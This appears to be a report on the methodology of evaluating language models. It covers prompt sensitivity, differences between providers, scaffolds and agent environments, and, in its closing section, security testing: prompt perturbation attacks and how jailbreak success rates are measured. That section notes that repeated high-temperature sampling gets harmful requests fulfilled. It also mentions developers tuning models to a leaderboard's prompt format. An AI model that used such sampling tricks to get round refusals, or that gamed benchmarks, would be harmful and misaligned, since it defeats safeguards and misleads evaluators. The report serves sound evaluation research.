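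Stanford's HELM team tried to standardise MMLU for both open and commercial models. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang describe how Google compared its Gemini Ultra with GPT-4. Gemini's score of 90.0% came from an elaborate method that involved step-by-step reasoning, while GPT-4's came from the usual prompt with five examples. With the usual prompt, Gemini scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

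In 2024 the team ran 25 models on all 57 subjects with the same five examples for each subject. It used generation scoring, which works without token probabilities, and published every prompt and response.

HELM's score was within 2 points of the developer's for 18 of the 25 models, and the largest gap was 5.0 points. All eight closed models scored lower in HELM than their developers had reported, by an average of 3.1 points, while 13 of the 17 open models scored slightly higher.

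One possible reason is that companies selling access to a model choose prompts that raise its scores. Another is that HELM underestimated chat models because its plain prompt suited them badly. The published scores don't show which explanation is right, and both may be.

The second explanation has some support, because HELM could not use the same prompt for every model. For Claude 2, Anthropic's service accepted only prompts laid out as a conversation. Claude 3 replied in full sentences despite the examples, so the team added an instruction to answer with a single letter. Without these changes, the test would have measured how well Claude handled an unfamiliar format.

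### Did developers adopt a standard?

In 2024, Gu and colleagues wrote that most developers didn't use the existing standard set-ups, and Mai and Liang found that most didn't report using an open evaluation library for MMLU.

OLMES has since become the basis for evaluating Ai2's own models, and a new tool now builds on it, according to Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026). Use outside Ai2 is better evidence that the standard works. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a small open model, ran the OLMES software on one of Ai2's models and got exactly the MMLU score that Ai2 had published, 26.9%. This is good evidence of reproducibility, although the score is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) used the OLMES software for all nine of its benchmarks so that differences in scores would reflect the training method and not the test.

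Other researchers still follow different conventions. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) scores each task with and without lettered choices, as OLMES does, but corrects for length per token and picks its worked examples at random. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in over 100 languages, uses log-likelihood scoring with a per-byte correction for base models and generation scoring for models that follow instructions. The Harness includes both versions. Each method suits its kind of model, but a base model and the chat model built from it are evaluated with different tests under the same name.

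Large developers often publish their own method in detail but don't apply it to rivals' models. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA released the software and settings behind most of its scores. For the two competing models, it used the developers' own figures if available, then figures from Artificial Analysis, and considered running the test itself only if neither source had one. On GPQA's science questions, the three models scored 73.0%, 73.4% and 71.5%. Differences this small are weak evidence that one model is better, because the scores may come from different prompts.

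The Harness' developers now largely follow model developers instead of trying to lead them. To choose a default prompt, they first look for a procedure that most developers of large models agree on. Failing that, they use a clear official implementation, then whatever most evaluators agree on, and only then their own preference among the common versions. Biderman and colleagues explain that model developers are harder to persuade than evaluators, and that many don't let outsiders run their models, so outsiders can match their figures only by copying their methods. This approach probably makes the defaults more widely useful, but it also gives much influence to the companies with the most to gain from high scores.

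Developers can also train their models for a fixed public prompt. Biderman and colleagues report that some tuned their models to the format of the Open LLM Leaderboard, including the characters that separated parts of the prompt. An evaluator who suspects this can use the Harness to run several prompts for the same task and report how much the scores vary.

### GPQA Diamond in four libraries

More recent libraries also differ in their prompts. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, compared how four of them run GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions. Each template contains the question and four choices, but the libraries differ in most other respects. In the table, a system message is an instruction that comes before the prompt, and temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens.

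| Library | Instructions in the template | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Evaluation Harness | Think step by step (after the choices) | None | 0.0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step and end with "Answer:" and a letter (before the question) | Varies by model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Give the final answer as a letter (after the choices) | None | 1.0 |
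| Groq's openbench | End with "Answer:" and a letter (before the question) | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

OpenAI appears twice, with different prompts and temperatures. The Harness also has other GPQA templates.

These differences seem to matter much less than those in the 2023 MMLU case. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open reasoning model, gpt-oss, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. Repeating the test with unchanged settings produced about as much variation, so chance could explain the whole range. Epoch AI also found that developers' published GPQA Diamond scores matched independent runs. It concluded that the prompt typically has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests, though this doesn't hold for tests of agents.

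The conclusion is plausible because a reasoning model writes at length before it answers, so the exact wording of the request probably has less influence on the final letter. But a test of 198 questions is too small to rule out an effect of 2 or 3 points, enough to reorder the three models in NVIDIA's comparison.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier work came from the scoring method. They gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt. On the harder part of ARC, Gemma-2, a small open model, scored from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring, depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and a judge model graded them, the standard deviation fell to half a point. A careful rule-based grader for mathematics gave results about as stable as the judge's, so evaluators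 don't necessarily need a judge model.

The researchers also measured how consistent the ranking of models was across prompts, where 1 means that it never changed. On GPQA Diamond, the figure for four open models rose from 0.15 with log-likelihood scoring to 0.50 with the judge. Adding three commercial models raised the judge's figure to 0.90, but the log-likelihood figure doesn't cover those models, so 0.15 and 0.90 are not directly comparable.

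A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. Human graders checked Gemma-2's responses to 50 GPQA Diamond questions under all 12 prompts. For 48% of the questions, at least one prompt changed whether the answer was right. These changes matter to anyone who uses the test to identify topics a model handles badly.

*RCScore* (2025) also found moderate to high sensitivity to instruction style on GPQA Diamond, with large differences among models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. New models may therefore not all be as steady as the one Epoch AI tested.

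Part of that steadiness comes from training. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), early versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models gained or lost as much as 15 points when researchers reworded the questions. NVIDIA then trained Nemotron 3 Nano on a mix of prompts, 75% with varied wording and 25% in a standard form. This roughly halved the variation across four benchmarks, including GPQA. An evaluator testing a new or unfinished model can't assume its developer did the same.

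## Running models and agents under stated conditions

Two evaluators can use the same questions, prompt and scoring code and still get different scores if they run the model on different systems. Few evaluators own the machines that a large model needs, so most pay a provider, a company that hosts the model and answers requests over the internet. To test an agent, they also have to choose a scaffold, tools and a computer for the agent to work on.

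An evaluation library controls only some of these conditions. When a provider hosts the model, the library can do the following:

| Condition | What the library can do |
|---|---|
| Scaffold, tools and instructions | Set them |
| Memory, time limit and network access of the agent's computer | Set them, if the underlying system enforces the limits |
| Interface (the format of requests and replies) | Choose one that the provider offers |
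| Token limit, temperature and reasoning setting | Request a value, which the provider may ignore |
| Provider, date, errors and number of tokens billed | Record them |
| Inference engine, numerical precision, hidden instructions and actual weights | Nothing, because it can't see them |

The inference engine is the program that runs the model, such as vLLM. Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each weight, and many providers reduce it to save memory (quantisation). Evaluators who host an open model themselves can choose every setting in the last row, but they can also choose wrongly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that these evaluators are particularly at risk of testing a degraded model.

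### The same model from different providers

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. It repeated the test 32 times with each provider, with reasoning effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) gives median scores of 93.3% at six providers, 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI.

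CompactifAI sells compressed versions of models, which probably explains its low score. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning setting, so the model used medium effort instead of the high effort requested. Microsoft fixed the fault within days, and Azure's score rose to 93.3%. The settings in an evaluator's log would not have revealed the problem, because they would have shown high effort.

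In a broader experiment, Epoch AI tested gpt-oss-120b at three reasoning levels, along with GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2, on GPQA Diamond. For each model and reasoning level, it changed only the provider. It averaged four runs for each combination, fewer than the usual 8 to 32, to save money. If a request still failed after three retries, its software counted the answer as wrong.

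Scores differed between providers for every model, though the size of the effect varied. Epoch AI found these faults:

- Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived, especially for GLM-4.6.
- Some returned empty or incomplete replies even though the model had not reached its token limit.
- Some cut replies off at a lower token limit than they advertised.
- Some had limits too low for the test. For example, gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens on GPQA Diamond, so Epoch AI left out providers that allowed fewer.
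- A few replies took longer than the ten-minute time limit.
- Occasionally a model repeated part of its answer until it ran out of tokens.
- Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning setting from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers. The low, medium and high settings therefore all gave the same performance.

Most of these are failures of the service, and they don't show that the provider runs a weaker copy of the model. Because Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, its experiment shows how much uncorrected errors can change a score. For its own published results, Epoch AI normally reruns a test until no errors remain. Rerunning recovers the points lost to rejected requests but would not reveal a lost reasoning setting, which produces no error message.

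Providers also served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than they served the established Qwen3. This is awkward for evaluators because people most want test results when a model is new.

### Checking what a provider serves

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) describes a way to check which model a provider is running. The evaluator asks for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" and compares them with the usual answers of 94 known models. With only forty answers, the evaluator can identify the right model 92.5% of the time.

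In October 2026 Parikh ran a longer version of this test on 96 OpenRouter endpoints, each of which is one provider's version of one model. Of these, 92 matched the advertised model. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick was serving Gemma 4, a model from a different company. Another mismatch was consistent with the right model running with its reasoning turned off, and the other two remained unexplained.

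Substitution therefore seems rare, but smaller differences are common. Answers from 22 endpoints, including the four mismatches, differed detectably from those of other providers of the same model. When no reasoning setting was specified, DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on nearly every call at 11 of its 15 endpoints, on 38% of calls at one, and never at the other three. OpenRouter normally chooses the provider, so an evaluator who keeps the defaults may be combining answers given with and without reasoning in one score. Naming the provider and setting the reasoning level in each request makes this less likely.

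Providers and developers can also add hidden instructions to the evaluator's message. These can show up in the bill, because providers usually charge for every input token. In Parikh's audit, Grok 4.7 was billed for 1,247 input tokens on a one-line question, while GPT-4o was billed for 12. Parikh couldn't see what the extra text contained. A normal bill doesn't rule out additions, since five models gave the current date without any extra charge. The whole audit took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20, so such a check is cheap.

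Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, propose treating a hosted model as a combination of eight things:

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

These are the model version, provider, interface, context limit (how much text the model can take in), price, speed, reliability and time of measurement. Price has no direct effect on a score, but time belongs on the list because Azure's 80% was a correct measurement of a service that no longer existed a few days later. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) also found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers replace a model's weights without notice.

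Moonshot investigated complaints that its Kimi models scored unusually low on benchmarks. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of these cases to wrong settings for how the model chooses tokens. Moonshot's service now enforces the recommended settings when the model reasons. The company also found widespread differences between its service and other providers', and released software to test for them. Moonshot competes with these providers, so it has a reason to cast doubt on them, but outsiders can rerun most of the tests. A full check took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

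The Network points out that the short trial run used to catch faults in a library can also reveal a badly served model, if the developer has described its own test well enough for others to repeat it.

### How one researcher recovered the gpt-oss scores

OpenAI published scores for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, without disclosing the scaffold or the full set of tools it had used. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) set out to reproduce those scores.

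Mavrin started with public logs of the larger gpt-oss-120b repairing software, in which the model had called a tool named `apply_patch` 860 times, although the scaffold did not provide one. Mavrin suspected that the model had learned to use the tool in training rather than hallucinated it. To find other such tools, Mavrin gave gpt-oss-20b prompts with no tools defined and recorded which tools it tried to call. When asked directly, the model listed more than 170 names, most of them made up, so Mavrin kept only the tools that it also tried to call.

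Given a prompt to explore some code, the model called the tool that lists a project's files 98.6% of the time when that tool was defined, compared with 29.4% when it wasn't. The model used the tools reliably when their definitions were in the system message, but not when they were in the developer message, where OpenAI's documentation puts them.

The other change was to the interface. Most services use a message format called Chat Completions, but OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a different one, Harmony. Mavrin built a scaffold that writes Harmony directly, which avoids a conversion that may distort the model's output. The results closely matched OpenAI's:

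| Test | OpenAI's score | Mavrin's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2–64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium reasoning | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3–57.7% |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium reasoning | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5–95.0% |

This is strong evidence that people outside OpenAI can reach the published scores. It doesn't show how much the tools and the message format each contributed, because Mavrin doesn't report scores with only one of these changes made. In the high-reasoning test, Mavrin also restarted runs that exceeded the context limit until the agent finished, which may have raised the score.

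Mavrin contrasts these results with a score of 26% on the public SWE-bench leaderboard and attributes the gap to the scaffold. But the 26% is for the larger gpt-oss-120b, for which OpenAI had published 62.4%. The 860 failed tool calls make the scaffold a plausible explanation, though Mavrin did not rerun the larger model to test it.

Other developers report that the interface affects scores. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's claim that its newer Responses interface raises scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, claims a 23-point difference between its own interface and Chat Completions on the customer-service test tau-bench. Both companies have an interest in promoting their preferred interfaces, but the gpt-oss result suggests that large effects are possible.

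### The agent's computer

An agent that writes and runs programs also needs memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. The company ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks at six resource levels, from the benchmark's exact specification to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the exact specification.

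Anthropic's system initially shut down a task as soon as it exceeded the specified memory, even briefly. The official leaderboard's system was more lenient, so the same specification produced different tests. Allowing tasks up to about three times the specified resources reduced crashes from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, while scores changed no more than chance would explain. Most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway.

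Above that level, the extra resources made some tasks easier. In one task that called for a statistical model, some agents first installed a large set of software packages. With little memory, the installation crashed before they had written any code. Other agents wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less memory. A tight limit therefore favours agents that use memory efficiently, while a looser one means that wasteful methods may also succeed. Both limits are reasonable test conditions, but two agents can rank differently under them.

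The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until evaluators have documented and matched the conditions. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to choose resource limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows how much an evaluator can specify. Epoch AI runs the test in Inspect, with a simple loop as the scaffold and tools for running commands and editing files. It caps each task at 2 million new tokens and 20 million cached ones, which are cheaper because the provider has already processed them. It blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the solution. It also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. In February 2026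 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the environments and the token limits, and scores rose significantly. It numbered the new version 2.0.0 and removed older results from its default chart because they came from a different test.

### How much the scaffold matters

On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold alone changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. These are the largest differences it found, so a typical change of scaffold probably matters less.

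An earlier review, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), reports an even larger gap. DeepSeek's R1-0528 model solved 33% of tasks with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a scaffold called Agentless. One reason for such gaps is that some models often failed to call the tools they were given.

The most dramatic figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of agents. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite gaps of 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 and nearly 48 for o4-mini. ("Harness" in their title means the scaffold.) They credit the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, but Sonnet 4.5 is not among the nine models in that paper's main experiment. The numbers match HAL's online leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, which compares SWE-Agent, a scaffold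 built for software repair, with HAL's general-purpose scaffold:

| Model | Scaffold | Tasks solved (of 50) | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-Agent | 34 | $505.92 | $14.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 17 | $128.19 | $7.54 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | SWE-Agent | 23 | $162.93 | $7.08 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | General | 6 | $57.58 | $9.60 |
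| o4-mini, low reasoning | SWE-Agent | 27 | $259.20 | $9.60 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | General | 3 | $87.03 | $29.01 |

Each row is a single run on 50 tasks, but gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. However, they are as much evidence about the general scaffold itself as about scaffolds overall. o3 solved no tasks with the general scaffold and GPT-4.1 solved one, although both solved 22 or more with SWE-Agent. Scores near zero from capable models suggest that the scaffold and the model were incompatible. Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail silently and make a model look worse than it is.

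A scaffold can greatly affect scores without changing how two models compare. Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 22 points with both scaffolds. The order of o4-mini and GPT-5 changes with the scaffold, but each leads by only three or four tasks.

### Accuracy and cost

Kapoor and colleagues compared the general scaffold with specialised scaffolds 24 times across two benchmarks. The general scaffold cost less in 20 comparisons, but it was less accurate in 11 of 12 on software repair and 9 of 12 on reproducing scientific papers. A scaffold with a lower total cost can still cost more per solved task. In the table, the general scaffold halves the cost per solved task for Sonnet 4.5 but triples it for o4-mini. HAL's costs also exclude the discount for cached tokens, which SWE-Agent uses, so SWE-Agent costs less in practice than the table suggests.

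Kapoor and colleagues also cite a web-browsing test in which one agent cost $171 and another cost $1,577, though their scores differed by only about two points. They present the cost difference as an effect of the scaffold, but the cheaper agent used GPT-5 and the other used Claude Sonnet 4, so part of the ninefold difference may come from the models and their prices.

A higher reasoning setting doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In 21 of 36 comparisons, accuracy stayed the same or fell. The settings are hard to compare across providers because "high" meant 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, and OpenAI does not publish its figure.

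Using one scaffold for every model makes differences in cost easier to interpret. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) runs every model with mini-SWE-agent, a simple open-source scaffold. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% at $1.29 per task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4% at $0.10. Claude Opus 5 therefore solved three more of the 500 tasks, at about 13 times the price per task.

### The case for disclosing the scaffold

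Zhang and colleagues argue against comparing models on long tasks without knowing which scaffold each one used, because the model receives only the input the scaffold gives it. The scaffold also determines what is kept from earlier steps, how a failed command is reported and whether the work is checked before submission. They conclude that, among models of similar ability, the choice of scaffold often affects the score at least as much as the choice of model.

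They state this in terms of variance, which measures how widely a set of numbers is spread. If B(M, H) is the score of model M with scaffold H, then

HV(M) = variance of B(M, H) across scaffolds, with the model fixed

MV(H) = variance of B(M, H) across models, with the scaffold fixed

One study ran three models with each of three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice per combination. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The improved one compressed old text and handled errors better, and the full one also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state.

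| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | HV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 12.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 13.7 |
| MV | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.2 | |

The average HV is 18.5 and the average MV is 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. The best model is also different in each column.

The ratio depends heavily on what the researchers chose to compare. They picked three models for their almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard, and they designed the scaffolds to differ. The minimal scaffold is weaker than anything a serious developer would use, and leaving it out roughly halves the ratio. The researchers don't claim that the ratio of 7.8 holds elsewhere, and they limit their argument to models of similar ability.

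Comparing each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds gives nine comparisons, and the models change order in six. Three of those six changes are weak evidence because they depend on a lead of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts.

Their theory also overstates how much the scaffold helps agents recover from errors. A capable model can read an error message and try again without special software, and Kapoor and colleagues found that agents often do so. But the practical advice doesn't depend on the theory or the exact ratio. The full scaffold raised every model's score by at least 8.5 points over the minimal one, so a reader can't interpret a 5-point lead without knowing which scaffold produced the scores.

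Zhang and colleagues accept two ways to compare models. An evaluator can use one named scaffold for all of them, or test every model with every scaffold and report the full grid of results. The smallest useful grid has two models and two scaffolds. Their grid cost $216, which many research groups can afford, though longer tasks would cost much more.

### Uniform or tuned conditions

The main argument for uniform conditions is that they isolate the model's effect on the results. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, runs every model with the same command-line scaffold. But a common scaffold may suit one model better than another, as the gpt-oss case suggests.

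Tuning the scaffold to each model gives a better idea of what the model can do, and may be closer to how customers use the model. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* therefore reports each combination of model and agent separately. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* does too, and it lets agents keep their own tools. But each round of tuning can also fit the scaffold to the test, so the score can rise even if the agent is no better at other work.

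One way to settle this is the rule mentioned earlier from the Network: keep the scoring fixed and let the purpose decide the rest. The Network's guidance formally excludes agents, though it says that many of the practices apply to them. Consider two invented models, each tested with a shared scaffold and with its developer's own:

| Model | Shared scaffold | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 64% |
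| B | 52% | 67% |

A company that plans to put a model into its own simple scaffold should look at the shared results and choose A. A company buying a finished coding assistant should compare the developers' scaffolds, where B leads by 3 points. A government agency that wants to know whether either model has a dangerous skill should use each model's best result and treat it as a lower bound.

The Network's rule therefore works for all three purposes. Evaluators can't use it to determine which model is better at programming in general, because the answer depends on the scaffold. Publishing only one column would hide this dependence.

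Scoring runs consistently is also difficult. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that METR's scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. The researcher found the fault by reading runs in which the developers' scaffolds had done much worse than METR's, then rescored those runs.

To limit over-tuning, the Network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets: a handful for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 tasks, about 50 would remain for the final score, and B's 3-point lead would amount to one or two tasks. The Network presents these shares only as a starting point, and an evaluator comparing systems with similar scores would need a larger final set. The split also can't undo tuning that a developer has already done on a public benchmark.

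METR's study is the closest real test of the example. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The study compared METR's general scaffolds with Claude Code on Claude Opus 4.5 and with Codex on GPT-5. Anthropic and OpenAI had built these products for their own models, so one might expect them to have a clear advantage.

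METR found no statistically significant difference in performance with either Claude Code or Codex. When it repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of samples and Codex in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. One possible reason for these findings is that both products are designed to work with a human user. In Codex, GPT-5 often finished a task by offering further help, although no user was present.

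The study doesn't fully match the example, because METR used a different general scaffold for each model. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with the simpler scaffold and GPT-5 with the more elaborate one. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might have used Codex better.

METR's result and the gpt-oss case are compatible if strong models adapt to unfamiliar tools more easily than weak ones. Epoch AI also reports that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. Vals AI's ranking suggests that a simple shared scaffold no longer limits the best models much on SWE-bench Verified, since another scaffold could add at most a few points to a score of 97%. The same may not hold for harder tasks, because SWE-bench Verified is nearly saturated and its fixes are public.

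A shared scaffold is a reasonable starting point for a leading model, with a small trial of the developer's own scaffold to check whether the shared one lowers the model's score. Before publishing a low score for a small or unusual open model, it is safer to try the message format and tools used in its training.

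## Testing security

A security test adds an attacker to an ordinary test. The attacker can be a person, another model or a program that alters text, and the score depends on both the model and the effort put into the attack. Libraries usually report the result either as the drop in the model's ordinary score or as the share of attacks that succeed.

### Altered prompts

The mildest attacks change the wording of a prompt and check whether the model still answers correctly. Zhu and colleagues built seven of them into PromptBench, along with a stock of ready-made altered prompts for people who don't want to generate their own. The attacks come from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. (It originally shared the library's name, so "PromptBench" in an older paper may mean the study.)

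Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, measure the damage with the performance drop rate:

drop rate = 1 − (score with the altered prompt ÷ score with the original prompt)

If a model scores 80% with the original prompt and 52% with the altered one, the drop rate is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. A rate of 0 means the attack had no effect, and a negative rate means the model scored higher with the altered prompt.

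Because the measure is relative, a fall from 40% to 26% also gives 0.35, although the model lost 14 points instead of 28. The measure also doesn't account for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that falls from 80% to 50% is doing no better than guessing, but its drop rate is only 0.375. Reporting both scores alongside the rate is safer.

The study covers four levels of alteration. All but the last have two attacks each:

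| Level | What changes | Average drop rate |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Letters added, removed or swapped, as in typos | 0.17 and 0.21 |
| Words | Synonyms or words that fit the context | 0.31 and 0.33 |
| Sentences | Irrelevant text at the end, such as random characters | 0.11 and 0.12 |
| Meaning | Wording typical of a translation from another language | 0.22 |

The paper's introduction gives an average drop of 39% for word changes, which doesn't match the 31% and 33% in its own results.

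The attacks alter the instruction but not the items. The same instruction comes before every item in a dataset, so one alteration can spoil all the answers. The researchers created 4,788 altered prompts and tested them on 13 datasets, including sentiment analysis, translation and mathematics. Generating each prompt took about 100 passes through a dataset on average, so they used samples, such as 564 questions from MMLU.

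The altered prompts are meant to imitate ordinary users' mistakes, and at least 85% of the people surveyed found them acceptable. But the attack searches for the most damaging typo, so the results are closer to the worst case than to everyday use. The effects also varied widely. For word changes, the standard deviation was about as large as the average, so some prompts barely lowered the score and others lowered it drastically.

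The researchers started with nine models and dropped three that did badly even with the original prompts. The rest had these average drop rates:

| Model | Average drop rate |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0.69 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.51 |
| ChatGPT | 0.18 |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.13 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 | 0.08 |

GPT-4's figure is probably too low, because the researchers tested it with prompts they had built against ChatGPT, and prompts tuned to one model's weaknesses are often less effective against another. They reused the prompts because attacking GPT-4 directly cost too much.

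Vicuna's figure may reflect the format of its answers more than its understanding. On a test of whether a text is positive or negative, its average drop rate was 0.83, so its average score under attack was at most 17%, while guessing would score about 50%. Most likely, Vicuna often stopped giving either of the accepted answers. Reading its replies would show whether this is right.

Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced the average drop rate from about 0.33 to 0.21. This is a simple defence, but it also means that drop rates from prompts with and without examples aren't comparable.

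These models are all from 2023 or earlier. *Brittlebench* (March 2026) runs similar tests on newer models, using six multiple-choice benchmarks that include MMLU and GPQA. It reports rank correlations, where 1 means that an alteration leaves the ranking unchanged. Without worked examples, the correlation was 0.82 for typos and 0.67 for a change involving quotation marks. With examples, it was 0.95 for typos and 0.74 for a change to the line breaks. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more robust on most of the benchmarks.

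An extra line break changed the ranking more than misspelled words did, even though it isn't an attack. A shared template gives every user the same line breaks, but the ranking may still depend on them.

### What counts as a successful attack

Attack success rate is the more common measure, but researchers define it differently. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) applies it to altered inputs, comparing the answers that an attack makes wrong with those the model originally got right. In research on jailbreaks, it usually means the share of harmful requests that the attacker gets the model to fulfil. A typo that makes a model misread a film review counts as a success only under the survey's definition.

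Even within jailbreak research, the rates often aren't comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The rates have to estimate quantities worth comparing, and the estimates have to be accurate. The paper argues that published studies often fail one or both conditions.

The number of attempts is a common reason for failing the first condition. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in K attempts is

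1 − (1 − p)^K

If an attack has a 2% chance of succeeding on each attempt, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Both figures describe the same model and attack, and a paper could report either one as the attack success rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues found such a mismatch in a study by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Llama-2-13B-chat. One attack varied the settings that control how the model chooses tokens, and had a success rate of 89%. The other added computed text to the request, and had a success rate of 31%. But Huang and colleagues generated 392 replies per request for the first attack (8 at each of 49 settings) and picked the most promising, while they generated only one for the second. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, 392 replies would include at least one success 98% of the time.

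Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much the sampling settings mattered by giving two Llama 2 chat models 100 harmful requests and collecting 49 replies at each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 replies rose as the settings became more random.

The success rates for one attempt and for 100 attempts can change independently because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose every request has a 2% chance of success per attempt. Within 100 attempts, about 87% of requests would succeed at least once. If half the requests had a 4% chance and the other half had none, the average for a single attempt would still be 2%, but only about 49% of requests would succeed within 100 attempts. In the Llama experiment, random settings gave a small chance of success to many requests that previously had none, and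 repeated attempts made those requests more likely to succeed at least once. An evaluator therefore can't convert a published single-attempt rate into a rate for 100 attempts without the results for each request.

Repeating an unaltered request can be nearly as effective as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 requests to Llama-2-7B-chat 50 times at a high temperature, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of them. An earlier study reported a success rate of 88% on this model for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, and below 60% for many of the others. The two experiments used different judges, so the 5-point gap is not reliable. Still, anyone who claims a new jailbreak works better than repeated requests should include a comparison between the two.

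The right number of attempts depends on which attacker the evaluator is considering. If a service suspends users after ten refused requests, the rate for ten attempts is informative. For a model that people can download, the number of attempts has no natural limit. A library can report the rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts from the same log, without running more attempts than the last figure alone requires.

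### Errors by the judge

Someone or something has to decide whether each attack worked. Most studies use a judge model, which makes two kinds of error: it misses some real successes and wrongly flags some failures. If a is the true success rate, the expected reported rate for single attempts is

reported rate = (share of successes caught × a) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − a))

If the true success rate is 5%, and a judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 4% of failures, the reported rate is 0.90 × 5% + 0.04 × 95% = 4.5% + 3.8% = 8.3%. Almost half of the reported successes are actually failures, even though the judge is right about 96% of the time.

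The error also makes improvements look smaller than they are. If the developer halves the true rate to 2.5%, the reported rate falls only from 8.3% to about 6.2%. A perfectly safe model would still have a reported rate of 4%. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them by subtracting 4 percentage points from the reported rate and dividing by 0.86 (the difference between 90% and 4%). Applied to the original 8.3%, this gives the true rate of 5%.

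Repeated attempts make false alarms a much bigger problem. Suppose the evaluator counts a request as fulfilled if the judge flags any of 100 replies. If the judge's errors were independent, the same judge would produce a 98% success rate even for a model that never complied. The actual figure would be lower because real judges tend to make the same mistake on similar replies, but a best-of-100 rate is hard to interpret unless a person checks the flagged replies.

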